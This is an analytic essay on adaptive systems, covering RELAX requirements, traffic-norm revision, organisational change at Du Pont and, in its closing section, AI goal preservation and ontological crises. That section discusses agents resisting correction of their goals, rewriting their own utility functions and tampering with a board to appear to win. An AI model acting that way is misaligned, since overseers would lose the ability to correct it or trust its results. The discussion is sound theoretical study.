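A list of fallbacks covers only the faults that somebody foresaw. Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues (2010), in *RELAX*, therefore designed a language for writing tolerance into the requirement itself. In one example, an office copies a worker's business contacts between her devices when she arrives and every 30 minutes afterwards. Because the network sometimes fails, the designer writes that the copying should start "as early as possible" after she arrives and repeat at intervals "as close as possible to" 30 minutes. The designer also records what is uncertain in the surroundings, which sensors can measure it, and which other requirements the tolerance affects.

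RELAX gives these phrases an exact meaning through fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Take the phrase "roughly 2", and suppose that its degree of truth is 1 at exactly 2 and falls in a straight line to 0 at 1.5 and 2.5. Then for a value *v*,

degree of truth = max(0, 1 − |*v* − 2| / 0.5),

which makes 2.25 "roughly 2" to degree 0.5. An ordinary bound would simply put 2.25 inside or outside.

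The longer case study is a house that looks after Mary, who is 65 and overweight and has high blood pressure. Some requirements stay absolute, such as raising an alarm if she shows no activity for a certain number of waking hours. Others become flexible, so the fridge should detect as many food packages as possible, and the house should use as little energy as possible in normal operation. Her liquid intake has both a flexible requirement, to be as close as possible to the ideal during the day, and an absolute one, that it must reach a minimum before bedtime.

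The fixed minimum matters because some of the flexible phrases can never fail outright. The degree of truth of "as early as possible", for example, shrinks as time passes but never reaches 0. Ashby's second loop acts only when a variable crosses a limit, and this phrase does not set one. Whittle and colleagues deliberately left such thresholds to whoever builds the system, to keep design decisions out of the requirements. They had not yet built tools for analysing RELAX requirements, and no industrial partner had applied the language independently.

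In Ashby's terms, *E* and *B* don't change while a RELAX system runs. The designer decides in advance how far each target can be relaxed, and the running system trades the targets off against one another. This handles unforeseen faults better than a list of fallbacks does, but it leaves a less definite record of when the system abandoned a target.

### Traffic norms that serve a higher objective

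A multi-agent system consists of many independent agents, such as cars with different owners, that share an environment. Its operator can't rewrite the agents, so it steers them with norms, which are rules, such as speed limits, that the agents may obey or break. The operator uses norms to pursue goals such as short journeys and few accidents, and a norm that serves these goals in good weather may not serve them in a storm.

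Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, designed a supervisor that revises norms for this reason. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with probabilities attached to the links between them. Theirs contains the time of day and the weather, the state of each norm (obeyed, broken or switched off), and whether each objective was achieved. The supervisor estimates the probabilities from observed traffic. Once they have settled, it checks whether the average probability of achieving the objectives is below a threshold the designer chose. If so, it revises the norms for the situation with the worst results, such as a stormy night.

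For a single norm, the decision goes like this:

- If the objectives do better with the norm switched off, switch it off or relax it.
- If the norm helps overall but the objectives do better when agents break it than when they obey it, relax it.
- If obedience helps, and agents were probably breaking the norm when the objectives failed, strengthen or alter it.
- If obedience helps, and agents were probably obeying it at the time, leave it alone or strengthen it.

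This reasoning is sensible, but it has the familiar weakness that the network allows for the time of day and the weather and not for causes it leaves out. Suppose drivers break a speed limit mostly when the road is empty. Journeys with speeding would then look quick and safe, and the supervisor might relax the limit, even though they were quick and safe because the road was empty.

The researchers tested the supervisor in a traffic simulation of a German town with 450 streets and 1,200 intersections, carrying 600 cars by day and 300 by night. A tenth of the cars were self-driving. The norms could prescribe one of two navigation services for these cars, or none, and one of three ways of controlling junctions, or none, giving 12 combinations. Each configuration assigned one combination to each of four situations (day or night, in normal or extreme weather), so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible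 configurations. The experiment used 84 of them. The objectives were to keep the average journey below 2.5 times its ideal duration and to have fewer than four accidents a day.

The experiment started from each of the 84 configurations and counted the revisions needed to reach an acceptable one. Of the five methods compared, two used the network and three searched nearby configurations without it.

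| Threshold for the objectives | Acceptable configurations | Mean revisions with the network | Mean revisions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 72.3 | 77.1 |
| 0.40 | 8 | 8.5 | 22.4 |
| 0.37 | 15 | 1.9 | 15.5 |

The network saved a great deal of searching when several configurations were good enough, but very little when only two were. Those two were unlike the rest, and every method tried nearby configurations first. Even those two had an average probability of only 0.54 of achieving the objectives, so the supervisor's options were all fairly poor.

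In *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz tested a later version on a simulated ring road. This version changes the fines for breaking a norm but not the norm itself, using estimates of how much different types of driver would pay to go fast or drive close to the car in front. In twelve experiments with 256 configurations each, the best of six strategies never averaged more than about 12 revisions. In the hardest experiment, where only three configurations were acceptable, the other strategies averaged between 20 and 52. If the norms are the essential variables, changing a fine is only a second-loop change, because it alters the pressure to meet the target but not the target itself.

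### Revising norms from records of journeys

The 2018 supervisor could choose only among twelve sets of norms that its designers had listed. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) built new norms from recorded behaviour. Each norm has three parts: a condition that starts it, a forbidden state, and a deadline that ends it. For example, a car that enters the second kilometre of a highway must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh.

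The method needs a set of recorded journeys, and a person or program outside it that labels each one good or bad for the operator's objectives. It treats the norm as a test for telling the two apart. Ideally, every bad journey breaks the norm and no good journey does. The score is

accuracy = (good journeys that comply + bad journeys that violate) / all journeys.

The program then builds variants of the norm from facts in the records, such as speeds, positions and vehicle types. To weaken a norm, it can narrow the starting condition (for example, to trucks only), narrow the forbidden state (above 90 km/h instead of 70) or let the norm expire in more circumstances. To strengthen a norm, it does the opposite. A variant can also combine both kinds of change. The program keeps the variant with the highest accuracy. Deciding whether a perfect norm exists is NP-complete, so in practice no known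 method is fast on large cases, and the program looks only for an improvement.

The researchers ran 100 simulations of a 10-kilometre highway, each with 1,500 cars and trucks and one speed norm picked at random. Three quarters of the drivers always obeyed the norm and the rest ignored it. A journey was good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's CO₂ emissions never reached 100 grams a second. The revising program had access only to the labels, not to this definition.

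On average, the original norms had an accuracy of 54 per cent. Weakening them raised this to 56 per cent, strengthening them to 75 per cent and altering them to 78 per cent. Choosing a variant at random gave 51 or 52 per cent, so the gain came from the selection. The original accuracy was low, since a norm that nobody broke would have scored about 52.5 per cent, the share of journeys that were good.

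Altering the norms raised accuracy from 53 to 78 per cent on journeys that came from the same simulations but that the program had not used. On new traffic with no norm in force, accuracy rose only from 50 to 59 per cent. The second comparison is more informative, because a revised norm would itself change how people drive. Neither comparison measures traffic after the operator enforces the new norm, and a speed limit that separates past journeys very well can still cause a jam when everybody has to obey it.

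The records can also lead the program to revise a norm in the wrong direction. Dell'Anna and colleagues described a speed limit so strict that everyone crawls and the road jams. Every journey complies with the limit but is still bad, so the records contain no sign that faster driving would help. The program can then only make the limit stricter, when the operator probably needs to relax it. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggested collecting records under several norms, and also under none. In Ashby's terms, the operator has to move the bounds deliberately from time to time to find out what lies outside them.

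### What stays fixed

Whether norm revision is a third loop depends on what one counts as the essential variables. If they are the norms, the supervisor revises *E* and *B*. If they are journey times and accidents, the norms are only settings for influencing traffic, and the supervisor is an elaborate second loop. The second description seems to fit better, because the supervisor stops when the objectives reach the designer's threshold and never changes the objectives or the threshold. (Whether a fixed objective of this sort amounts to lock-in is a separate matter.)

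Evolution requirements come closer to a third loop, because they can change a requirement without checking the change against any higher objective. The only safeguard is the list of permitted changes that the stakeholders wrote. The advantage of such a list is that people can read every permitted change before the system runs, forbid the ones they dislike, limit how often the others happen, and find each change in the log afterwards. The clinic's limit can go to 4 hours but never to 40, because no rule allows it. With the data-driven method, people can still read and veto a new norm, but they can't read all the candidates beforehand. In the highway experiments, the program could build as many as 1,024 combinations of facts for a single part of a norm.

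Souza and colleagues noted that rules can give different results when run in a different order, that two rules can make conflicting demands at the same moment, and that their program could not handle several failures at once. They left designers to keep the rules consistent, which gets harder as the list grows.

A rule that counts failures also doesn't identify their causes. Such a rule could have widened the target range for £M3 every time Britain missed it, whether or not £M3 was still related to inflation. The rules could have replaced £M3 with an inflation target only if they had already included that target. Similarly, Souza and colleagues stated that software can make the changes automatically only if programmers have already implemented R and every version that might replace it.

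The 2022 method loosens this condition for norms, which it can assemble from recorded facts, but not for objectives. If a city council started to care about noise instead of CO₂, it could label the same journeys differently, and the program would revise the speed limits to match. The program could not have proposed noise as an objective, because its records contain only positions, speeds, distances and vehicle types.

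## Finding variables that nobody listed in advance

City residents can complain about traffic noise even if no program records it, because they have a word for what bothers them. Geoghegan and Pangaro considered a harder case, in which a company has a problem that its staff have no words for.

### Errors that a firm cannot describe

Let *V* be all the variables that a firm's staff can name and discuss. The essential variables *E* are a small part of *V*. If the firm needs a variable outside *V*, its staff have to expand their vocabulary before *E* can include it.

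Geoghegan and Pangaro distinguish two kinds of error. Staff can describe a first-order error, such as poor control of stock, and correct it by adjusting how they deal with customers and suppliers. A second-order error occurs when the firm needs a different class of behaviour to survive and staff cannot describe what is wrong in its current language.

Both men had already helped write an essay on how a firm gets into this state. *Notes on the Role of Leadership & Language in Regenerating Organizations* (Dubberly, Esmonde and colleagues, 2002) argues that people who solve the same problems every day develop a shorthand, which helps them agree quickly but covers fewer subjects over time. This does no harm in a stable market, but when the market changes, the staff may be unable to discuss the change or even notice it. The essay also argues that new language has to come from outside, and that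 firms often dismiss it because it is technically demanding. Its historical example is Voltaire's *Philosophical Dictionary* of 1764, which it links to the fall of the French monarchy 25 years later. That is weak support for a general principle, and the essay describes its own statements as "axiomatic".

People may also interpret a new idea as a version of an old one. In Geoghegan and Pangaro's example, leading physicists in 1905 saw Einstein's special relativity as an improvement to the existing theory of electrodynamics. They didn't begin to grasp what it implied about time until around 1910.

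Geoghegan and Pangaro use the term "social essential variable" for two things. For the firm, it means a shared truth, such as the belief that productivity means cheaper work. For an employee, it means status, identity, income and job security. A shared truth is not an essential variable in Ashby's sense, because it isn't a quantity with limits, and is closer to a decision about which variables belong in *E*. An employee's income fits Ashby's definition much better.

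This ambiguity obscures what may be the best part of the argument, which is that changing a firm's essential variables can push its employees' own essential variables out of bounds. A manager whose skills the new business doesn't need will then try one response after another until the danger passes, as in Ashby's second loop, and the response that works may be to stop the change.

### Invention, discovery and efficiency

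Geoghegan and Pangaro divide change into three classes. Invention opens a new subject, which they call a new "semantic space". Discovery solves specific problems within that subject and produces the terms people need to work on it. Efficiency means doing the same thing for less.

Their main example is the computer chip. In the 1960s Carver Mead asked how many computing elements could fit on a given area of silicon. At the time, engineers built circuits from separate components mounted on a board, and circuit design and the physics of silicon had separate vocabularies. Mead's calculation needed both, because it raised the questions of how narrow a line etched in silicon could be and still carry a reliable signal, and how much heat a dense circuit would produce. Posing these questions was invention, answering them in practice was discovery, and fitting in twice as many transistors every two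 years was efficiency. Mead's estimate of the limit was far too low, and everyday devices now exceed it, but engineers had gained a new quantity to work on.

In Ashby's terms, improving efficiency means finding a better *s* while leaving *E* unchanged. Invention enlarges *V*, and discovery makes the new members of *V* precise enough to measure and act on. Geoghegan and Pangaro hold that the sequence runs only one way, from invention to discovery to efficiency. Once a firm has removed the waste from a process, further savings won't lead it back to discovery in the same subject. They also think each class of change suits a different type of person, with different values and interests.

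Their other example is synthetic fibres. Chemists found ways to detect very large molecules, others used this knowledge to create nylon and polyester, and manufacturers then learned to make them more cheaply. Both examples are successes that played out across whole industries, so they illustrate the order of the three classes but give little evidence about whether a single company can go through them on purpose.

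### The cost of changing

"Bio-cost" is Geoghegan and Pangaro's name for the time, attention and energy that a living system uses to get what it wants. When these demands are too great, they cause stress, and people under stress reject complexity. Dubberly Design Office's *Systems Theory in Design* (2020), a slide deck, counts stress as a fourth component and adds that bio-cost uses up people's reserves of enthusiasm.

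To show how the effort required depends on the method, Geoghegan and Pangaro borrow a puzzle from Ashby. Someone has to get 1,000 wheels to stop with the letter A facing up, and each spin of a wheel has a 50% chance of success.

- Spinning all the wheels together, and starting again unless every one is right, takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts on average, a number with 302 digits.
- Spinning one wheel until it is right, and then moving to the next, takes about 2,000 spins.
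- Spinning all of them, and then spinning only the failures again, also takes about 2,000 spins but finishes in about 11 rounds.

In Geoghegan and Pangaro's experience, firms very often try the first method, changing everything at once and hoping it works. The third method is the fastest, but they recommend the second because people cannot follow so many moving parts or keep up with the communication between them. This is plausible, but they have no measurements of bio-cost to compare with the time lost, and a failing firm may not have that time.

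The puzzle also assumes that everyone knows which letter is correct, but a firm replacing an essential variable has not yet agreed on the new one. And a finished wheel has to stay put while the others spin, whereas Geoghegan and Pangaro themselves describe a firm as a system in which every team has to interact with all the others. So the arithmetic is a reason to introduce a new variable one department at a time, if the departments are separate enough, but it doesn't help anyone choose that variable in the first place.

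### The Prince and the Queen

Geoghegan and Pangaro give the job of choosing to a role they call the Queen, which either one person or a group can fill. The Prince is the chief executive, who has to promise a bright future immediately and so thinks in terms of today's efficiencies. An ordinary research department doesn't solve the problem because it answers to the Prince. The Queen doesn't answer to him, and she has her own resources and full control over the place where new ideas develop. She can't force or schedule inventions, but she can recognise those that suit the firm's history and resources, and turn each into a specific project called a "focusing problem".

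A focusing problem has to pass six tests:

1. It replaces some processing of material and energy with information that people can act on.
2. It has economic potential, meaning that removing the uncertainty is worth something.
3. It fits the firm's history and what its people can imagine themselves doing.
4. The firm can define the kinds of expertise it needs and get access to them.
5. Some people already want to work on it.
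6. It can teach the rest of the business, so that others can repeat what the project learns.

The first test narrows the search a great deal because it builds in Geoghegan and Pangaro's earlier conclusion that wealth now comes from lowering the cost of reducing uncertainty. The Queen may find new products and new terms, but Geoghegan and Pangaro have largely picked the new essential variable for her. If a firm's real trouble were pollution, a good project to reduce it could fail the first test.

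Instead of the Prince and the Queen, the 2002 essay had a Manager and an Entrepreneur, whose work was complementary. The Entrepreneur translated inventions into language that the organisation understood. In the later paper, the Prince and the Queen cannot hold a conversation. That strengthens the case for the Queen's independence but makes it harder to see how the firm would adopt what she finds, since the Prince still runs the rest of it.

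### The pantyhose project at Du Pont

Geoghegan and Pangaro developed these ideas partly from a failed project at the chemical company Du Pont. The product was pantyhose, though they thought any product that met the tests would have worked. A customer would specify a pair through software that showed the price and feasibility of each choice. A network would send the complete specification to the manufacturing machines, and the factory would make the pair only after the customer had paid. There would be no unsold stock, and designers and retail buyers would not have to guess months ahead what people would want.

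The old measure could count against such a plan. Suppose a factory makes 100 pairs at $1 each and sells 70. Its cost per pair made is $1, but its cost per pair sold is about $1.43. A made-to-order factory that spends $1.30 on each pair and sells every one looks 30 per cent worse on cost per pair made, but about 9 per cent better on cost per pair sold.

The planners worked out the economics, production and distribution in full, and expected productivity to rise tenfold. They also expected status to move from the vice presidents to system designers, network engineers and the people who built the machines. Du Pont dismissed the project just as it was about to start. Geoghegan and Pangaro attribute this to resistance, "conscious or unconscious", from people whose way of living the project threatened.

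Geoghegan and Pangaro may be right, but they give only the planners' side. They report no trial, no sales and no explanation from the executives who said no. A company might also refuse such a project because the machines weren't ready, customers might not care enough about fit, or a tenfold gain sounded too good to be true. They predicted that somebody outside the existing industry would eventually do it, but they set no date, so the prediction would be hard to disprove.

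The case also fits awkwardly with Geoghegan and Pangaro's theory of language. "Cost per pair sold" is an ordinary accounting term that managers could follow without knowing any cybernetics. If the planners had worked out the economics in full, the executives probably had the words to discuss the plan, and they may have understood it well enough to see what it would do to their jobs. If the firm lacked the vocabulary, it needed new terms and people to teach them. If the managers resisted because they stood to lose, they needed something like a guaranteed income or a place in the new business. Geoghegan and Pangaro use both explanations but have no evidence to distinguish them.

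Geoghegan and Pangaro report that the project had all six characteristics of a focusing problem. The third is that the project fits what the firm's people can see themselves doing, but the vice presidents apparently could not see themselves doing this one. Either the project lacked the third characteristic or having all six is not enough. Geoghegan and Pangaro took the second view and added the independent Queen as a further condition. That is a reasonable lesson, but this failure cannot confirm the condition because they derived the condition from it.

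They know of firms that changed in other ways. IBM brought in a new chief executive, Lou Gerstner, in the 1990s, and thousands of employees lost their jobs. Nokia once dealt in wood, rubber and electrical cables, and they credit its chief executive with moving the company's discussions on to mobile phones. They write of change by design, with a protected Queen, "We don't know that this has ever been done". They find some support in "skunkworks", projects that staff hide from the executives, and in spin-off companies that the executives can't reach. But people mostly remember the ones that succeeded, so a test of whether protection helps would also have to count the hidden projects that wasted their money.

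### Deutsch and Pask on changing goals

Karl Deutsch, a political scientist, had applied cybernetics to government decades earlier. A footnote in his *Mechanism, Organism, and Society* (Deutsch, 1951) says that knowing about "goal changing feedbacks" makes Faust no more trivial than knowing about refraction makes a sunrise. He evidently thought one could analyse a change of goal as a mechanism. Another footnote describes army ants, whose roles are so fixed, and whose choice of path is so limited, that a whole column can close into a circle. Each ant keeps following the group until most of them are dead.

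Deutsch's later paper, *Political Self-awareness, Autonomy, and Sovereignty* (1966), supplies some parts of such a mechanism. It held that a system can store images of its goals and apply them to its later behaviour. It also distinguished primary messages, which concern events outside the system, from secondary messages, which concern other messages. A report that a harvest has failed is a primary message, and a note that three ministries ignored the report is a secondary one. Secondary messages let a system "know" that it knows something. The managers of Geoghegan and Pangaro's firm, by contrast, don't know that they don't know. A record of ignored reports might help them, but only if somebody had been able to write the reports.

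Alker, in *The Power of Networks*, lists "goal-changing abilities" and self-determination among Deutsch's measures of a political system's growth. Powell (1985), in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, describes Deutsch's "creative intelligence function", the ability to invent and carry out fundamentally new policies, partly by combining information into new patterns. But a new policy can still serve an old goal. For example, a government that replaces food subsidies with cash payments may have changed only *s*.

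Deutsch was also concerned with messages that arrive but have no effect. Alker quotes Deutsch's definition of an extreme ideology as one that overrides urgent messages from reality with preferred ones. This seems to describe what happened at Du Pont better than a missing vocabulary does, since the planners had delivered their message in detail.

Carradore counts Deutsch's work among the first completely cybernetic treatments of politics, and concludes that cybernetics as a whole portrayed self-regulated society as order. That portrayal fits Ashby's two loops better than a third loop that revises the essential variables.

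Geoghegan and Pangaro cite Gordon Pask, the cybernetician who supervised Pangaro's doctorate, for the idea that new distinctions arise when people from separate fields coordinate their perspectives, as circuit design and physics came together in Mead's question. So a firm looking for a variable outside its *V* should arrange conversations between specialists who don't normally talk. Such conversations produce many new terms, but most will not be useful for steering a company.

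### What researchers have measured

The closest evidence concerns double-loop learning, in which people question their aims as well as their methods. Of the 128 studies that Auqui and Furlan reviewed, 45 tried to measure it. Of these 45, 24 relied on surveys alone, and only five included observation of what people did. This is a serious weakness because surveys record the principles people describe, and Argyris and Schön's theory of double-loop learning starts from the premise that people sincerely describe one set of principles and act on another. Auqui and Furlan also object when researchers see a team working differently and count this as double-loop learning without checking whether its aims changed.

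Several studies in the review tracked particular activities and found little double-loop learning. Mazur and colleagues classified 504 instances of employees improving their work, and only 26, about 5 per cent, counted as double-loop. Stavropoulou and colleagues examined 35 papers on systems for reporting incidents in hospitals, and the evidence in 33 of them amounted to single-loop learning, such as direct improvements to clinical settings. Vashdi and colleagues adapted the Israeli Air Force's briefings and debriefings for surgical teams, and the teams' learning was mostly single-loop.

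Mitchell and colleagues came closest to testing whether new vocabulary is enough to change which variables a system treats as essential. They worked with a company that had begun to report its social and environmental results alongside its financial ones, and found little evidence of change in its assumptions, values or mission. The company had named the new variables and included them in its reports, but it still did not treat them as essential. One company is not enough to show that this holds generally.

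Other findings in the review count against Geoghegan and Pangaro's proposal to keep the chief executive away from the Queen. Seventeen of the studies identify a lack of leaders committed to reflection as the main obstacle. Hardless and colleagues, whose training programme changed very little, concluded that it should have involved people with the power to drive change. Vashdi and colleagues partly blamed a procedure that did not require the surgical teams to report to executives. Perhaps a new idea needs protection from executives while a small group develops it, and their support when the rest of the firm has to adopt it.

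Geoghegan and Pangaro's one-way sequence is also doubtful. Researchers argue in fourteen studies that continuous-improvement tools, which belong to Geoghegan and Pangaro's efficiency class, can lead people to question their assumptions. Stålberg and Fundin found more double-loop learning in companies with more mature lean production, a method of removing waste. The weak measurements limit this finding too, and Mazur's 5 per cent came from employees using a tool of the same kind.

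Auqui and Furlan conclude that attempts to produce double-loop learning seldom work. The programmes they describe could take 18 to 24 months and involved repeated sessions of reflection. This is consistent with Geoghegan and Pangaro's view that such change is difficult and slow, but it doesn't show that a Queen would make it more likely. The closest thing to a Queen in the review is the innovation laboratory, a workspace set aside for creative work. Lewis and Moultrie argued that such laboratories can lead to double-loop learning, but a separate workspace doesn't give anyone the power to overrule a chief executive. A proper test would give some divisions of a large company a protected group, leave similar divisions without one, and follow every project for several years, including abandoned ones.

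### Whether the Queen's judgement is a standard

The Queen rejects most of the inventions she looks at, so she is more than a source of ideas. But that doesn't necessarily mean the firm should adopt whatever she selects. If a firm's managers can be unaware of their own ignorance, she can be too. She couldn't tell from the Prince's refusal whether her project was too new for him to understand or simply bad, and if nobody may overrule her, the firm can't find out either.

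Geoghegan and Pangaro define a good investment as one that creates a surplus which the firm can reinvest in the same business to produce a greater surplus. They don't present this definition as a check on the Queen, but it can serve as one, because her choices are forecasts, and the firm can test them by whether the surplus appears. Her judgement is therefore better treated as a source of proposals and a first filter on them. She cannot have the final say in their scheme, because a project she admired that never made money would count as a bad investment.

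A firm could protect her and still hold her to this. It might give her a fixed budget for three years, forbid the Prince to cancel a project during that time, and have both of them agree beforehand on what would count as failure. Du Pont could have tried made-to-order pantyhose with one machine and a few hundred customers, and compared the cost per pair sold with that of its ordinary business. But an early trial can lead a firm to reject a sound idea, because customers might need a year to get used to ordering this way, or the savings might appear only at a much larger scale.

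Surplus also leaves out something Geoghegan and Pangaro wanted to protect. They began by asking how a company could renew itself without shedding its people, but a new business can earn a surplus after dismissing most of the old staff. Surplus does have an advantage, which is that the Prince and the Queen can both count money even if they agree on nothing else. If the new variable had no price, such as the noise that bothers a city's residents, they would first have to agree on what to count.

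## Carrying a fixed goal across a change of concepts

If Geoghegan and Pangaro are right about Du Pont, its managers blocked a change of aims because the change threatened their own positions. A computer program has no such position to protect, but one that plans ahead can still have a reason to keep its aims. An agent built with no third loop and one permanent goal would tend to resist changes to that goal. It could still run into trouble if it learned a better model of the world that didn't contain the things the goal refers to.

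Most work on this problem represents a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible state or history of the world, with higher numbers for better ones. Ashby's scheme is a simple case, in which the number is 1 when every essential variable is within its bounds and 0 otherwise.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

Suppose an arsonist offers to change the program of a book-loving agent so that it aims to burn books. The agent predicts that the change would leave fewer books and refuses, because it judges the outcome by its present goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave a version of this example in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), and argued that advanced AI systems will generally try to preserve their utility functions. In the paper behind the talk, *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), he calls such tendencies drives because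 they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom limited the argument to final goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), because an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. In Ashby's terms, the agent changes *s* freely and protects *E* and *B*. Both writers also listed exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify that it has, because otherwise nobody would make deals with it. It might delete part of a very large utility function to save storage. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. In each case, the agent changes its goal because doing so serves the goal it already has.

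Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument into mathematics and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. In their model, each action has two parts: a move in the world, and a choice of the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value of

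*u*(*h*₁) + γ*u*(*h*₂) + γ²*u*(*h*₃) + …,

where *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the histories after each coming step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. This leaves two things open. The *u* in the sum could be the agent's present utility function or the one it will have later, and the agent may or may not foresee that a new utility function would change its own behaviour.

Their example is a chess program that gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always equals 1. To add some invented numbers, suppose it wins 60 per cent of its games when it tries to win and 10 per cent when it doesn't care. The last two columns show the average utility per game that each kind of agent expects.

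| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its future moves to follow | If it keeps its goal | If it switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Either policy | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have then | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent switches. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may switch by accident. The realistic agent refuses because it foresees that it would stop trying to win. Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal policy (rule for choosing actions) for a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) had earlier proved only that at least one optimal policy makes no changes.

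"Harmless" here means harmless as judged by the agent's first goal. If the designers specified that goal badly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it, which is one route to lock-in. If they meant the agent to learn its goal gradually, it may have a reason to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out that the chess program will keep its goal but tamper with the board so that it appears to win.

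### When the goal refers to something that is not there

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the utility function takes the agent's actions and perceptions as its input. The agent has these whatever it comes to believe about the world, so the case of a goal whose subject has disappeared doesn't arise in the theorem. It can arise for goals about the outside world.

Wei Dai's essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a hypothetical robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, people and pets, and its utility function takes these as input. A prankster replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics. The new model is more accurate, but it has no entry for a coin, so the utility function returns an error and the robot crashes. Protecting the utility function from changes would not have prevented the crash,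 because the prankster changed only the model.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis". An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. The agent is in a crisis when it adopts a new model that leaves out things its goal depends on. De Blanc's example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them at all.

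### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc proposed a way to translate the old utility function so that it applies to the new model. It works for models with a finite number of states. Each time the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and that state produces an observation with some probability. For each action *m*, a matrix *T*ᵐ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Another matrix, *A*, holds the probabilities of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Both models must have the same possible actions and observations.

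The old utility function *U* accepts only old states, so the method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, which means that it can spread one new state over several old states, such as half on one and half on another. The utility of a new state *j* is then the average

(*U*∘φ)(*j*) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ *U*(*i*),

where φᵢⱼ is the share of new state *j* that the map places on old state *i*.

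De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, whatever labels their states have. If the models are the same apart from their labels, φ should match them perfectly, and if they are nearly the same, it should come close. The method therefore searches for φ together with a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, such that each model can stand in for the other. (The paper writes ψ as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.)

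To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one can translate the new state into old states with φ, apply the old model's prediction *T*₀, and translate the result back with ψ. The composite ψ*T*₀φ should be close to the new model's own prediction, *T*₁. The translated states should also produce nearly the same observations, so *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁. Both conditions have to hold in the other direction too.

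The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q* it is

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ),

which is 0 when the two are the same and infinite when *q* rules out something that *p* allows. For matrices, the method adds up the divergences of the columns. It then chooses φ and ψ to minimise

Σₘ *D*(*T*₁ᵐ ‖ ψ*T*₀ᵐφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₘ *D*(*T*₀ᵐ ‖ φ*T*₁ᵐψ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ).

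(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. This version follows the paper's text.)

The utility function does not appear in this sum, so the map is chosen without regard to the goal, and the goal is then translated using whatever map results.

### A corridor with a fifth place

The test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. It can step left or right, and at either end a step into the wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places, perhaps by counting four steps from one end to the other instead of three.

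De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The best map from ten runs was:

| Old place | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's original goal was to stand at the right end, so *U* was 1 in old place four and 0 elsewhere. The translated goal is the last row of the table, with a utility of 1 in new place five and 0 elsewhere, which agrees with common sense. De Blanc considered the alternative that the agent should stop at the fourth place from the left, but thought it stretched plausibility. The method avoids that result because the agent sees a wall on its right in old place four and new place five, but not in new place four. A graded goal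 also keeps its order. If utility was 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the new values are 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

*Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, points out that writers on AI usually choose examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. The right end of a corridor is such an example. A different goal, to be in the third place, is less obvious. Its utility was 1 in old place three and 0 elsewhere, so the third row gives its translation:

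- new place three gets 0 × 0.503 + 1 × 0.496 = 0.496;
- new place four gets 1;
- the other three places get 0.

In the old corridor, the third place from the left was also the place next to the right end. In the new corridor these are different places, and the old goal doesn't specify which one matters. The map gives a full score to new place four, which is next to the right end, because one step right from there reaches the end, as it did from old place three. It gives new place three about half. But a designer who had counted from a door on the left would have wanted new place three.

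In this corridor, the choice happens to do no harm. The agent can't stand still in the middle, so it does best by stepping back and forth between places three and four, which gives an average utility of about 0.75. It then spends half its time in each, which is as much as either reading of the goal would allow. If it could stand still, it would stay in place four and never visit place three.

The program also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves. De Blanc printed only the best, so the paper doesn't show whether the others would have changed the agent's behaviour. Some maps could, because the corridor looks the same from both ends and a map therefore gets the same score as its mirror image. If one map placed all of new place three on old place two, its mirror image would place it all on old place three. The "third place" goal would then give new place three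 a utility of 0 under the first map and 1 under the second. If an agent ended up with one of these maps, its goal would depend partly on the random numbers the search started from.

According to the paper, translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true for most of the old places but less so for new place three, which is recovered with a probability of only 0.276. Some loss is unavoidable when five places are mapped onto four.

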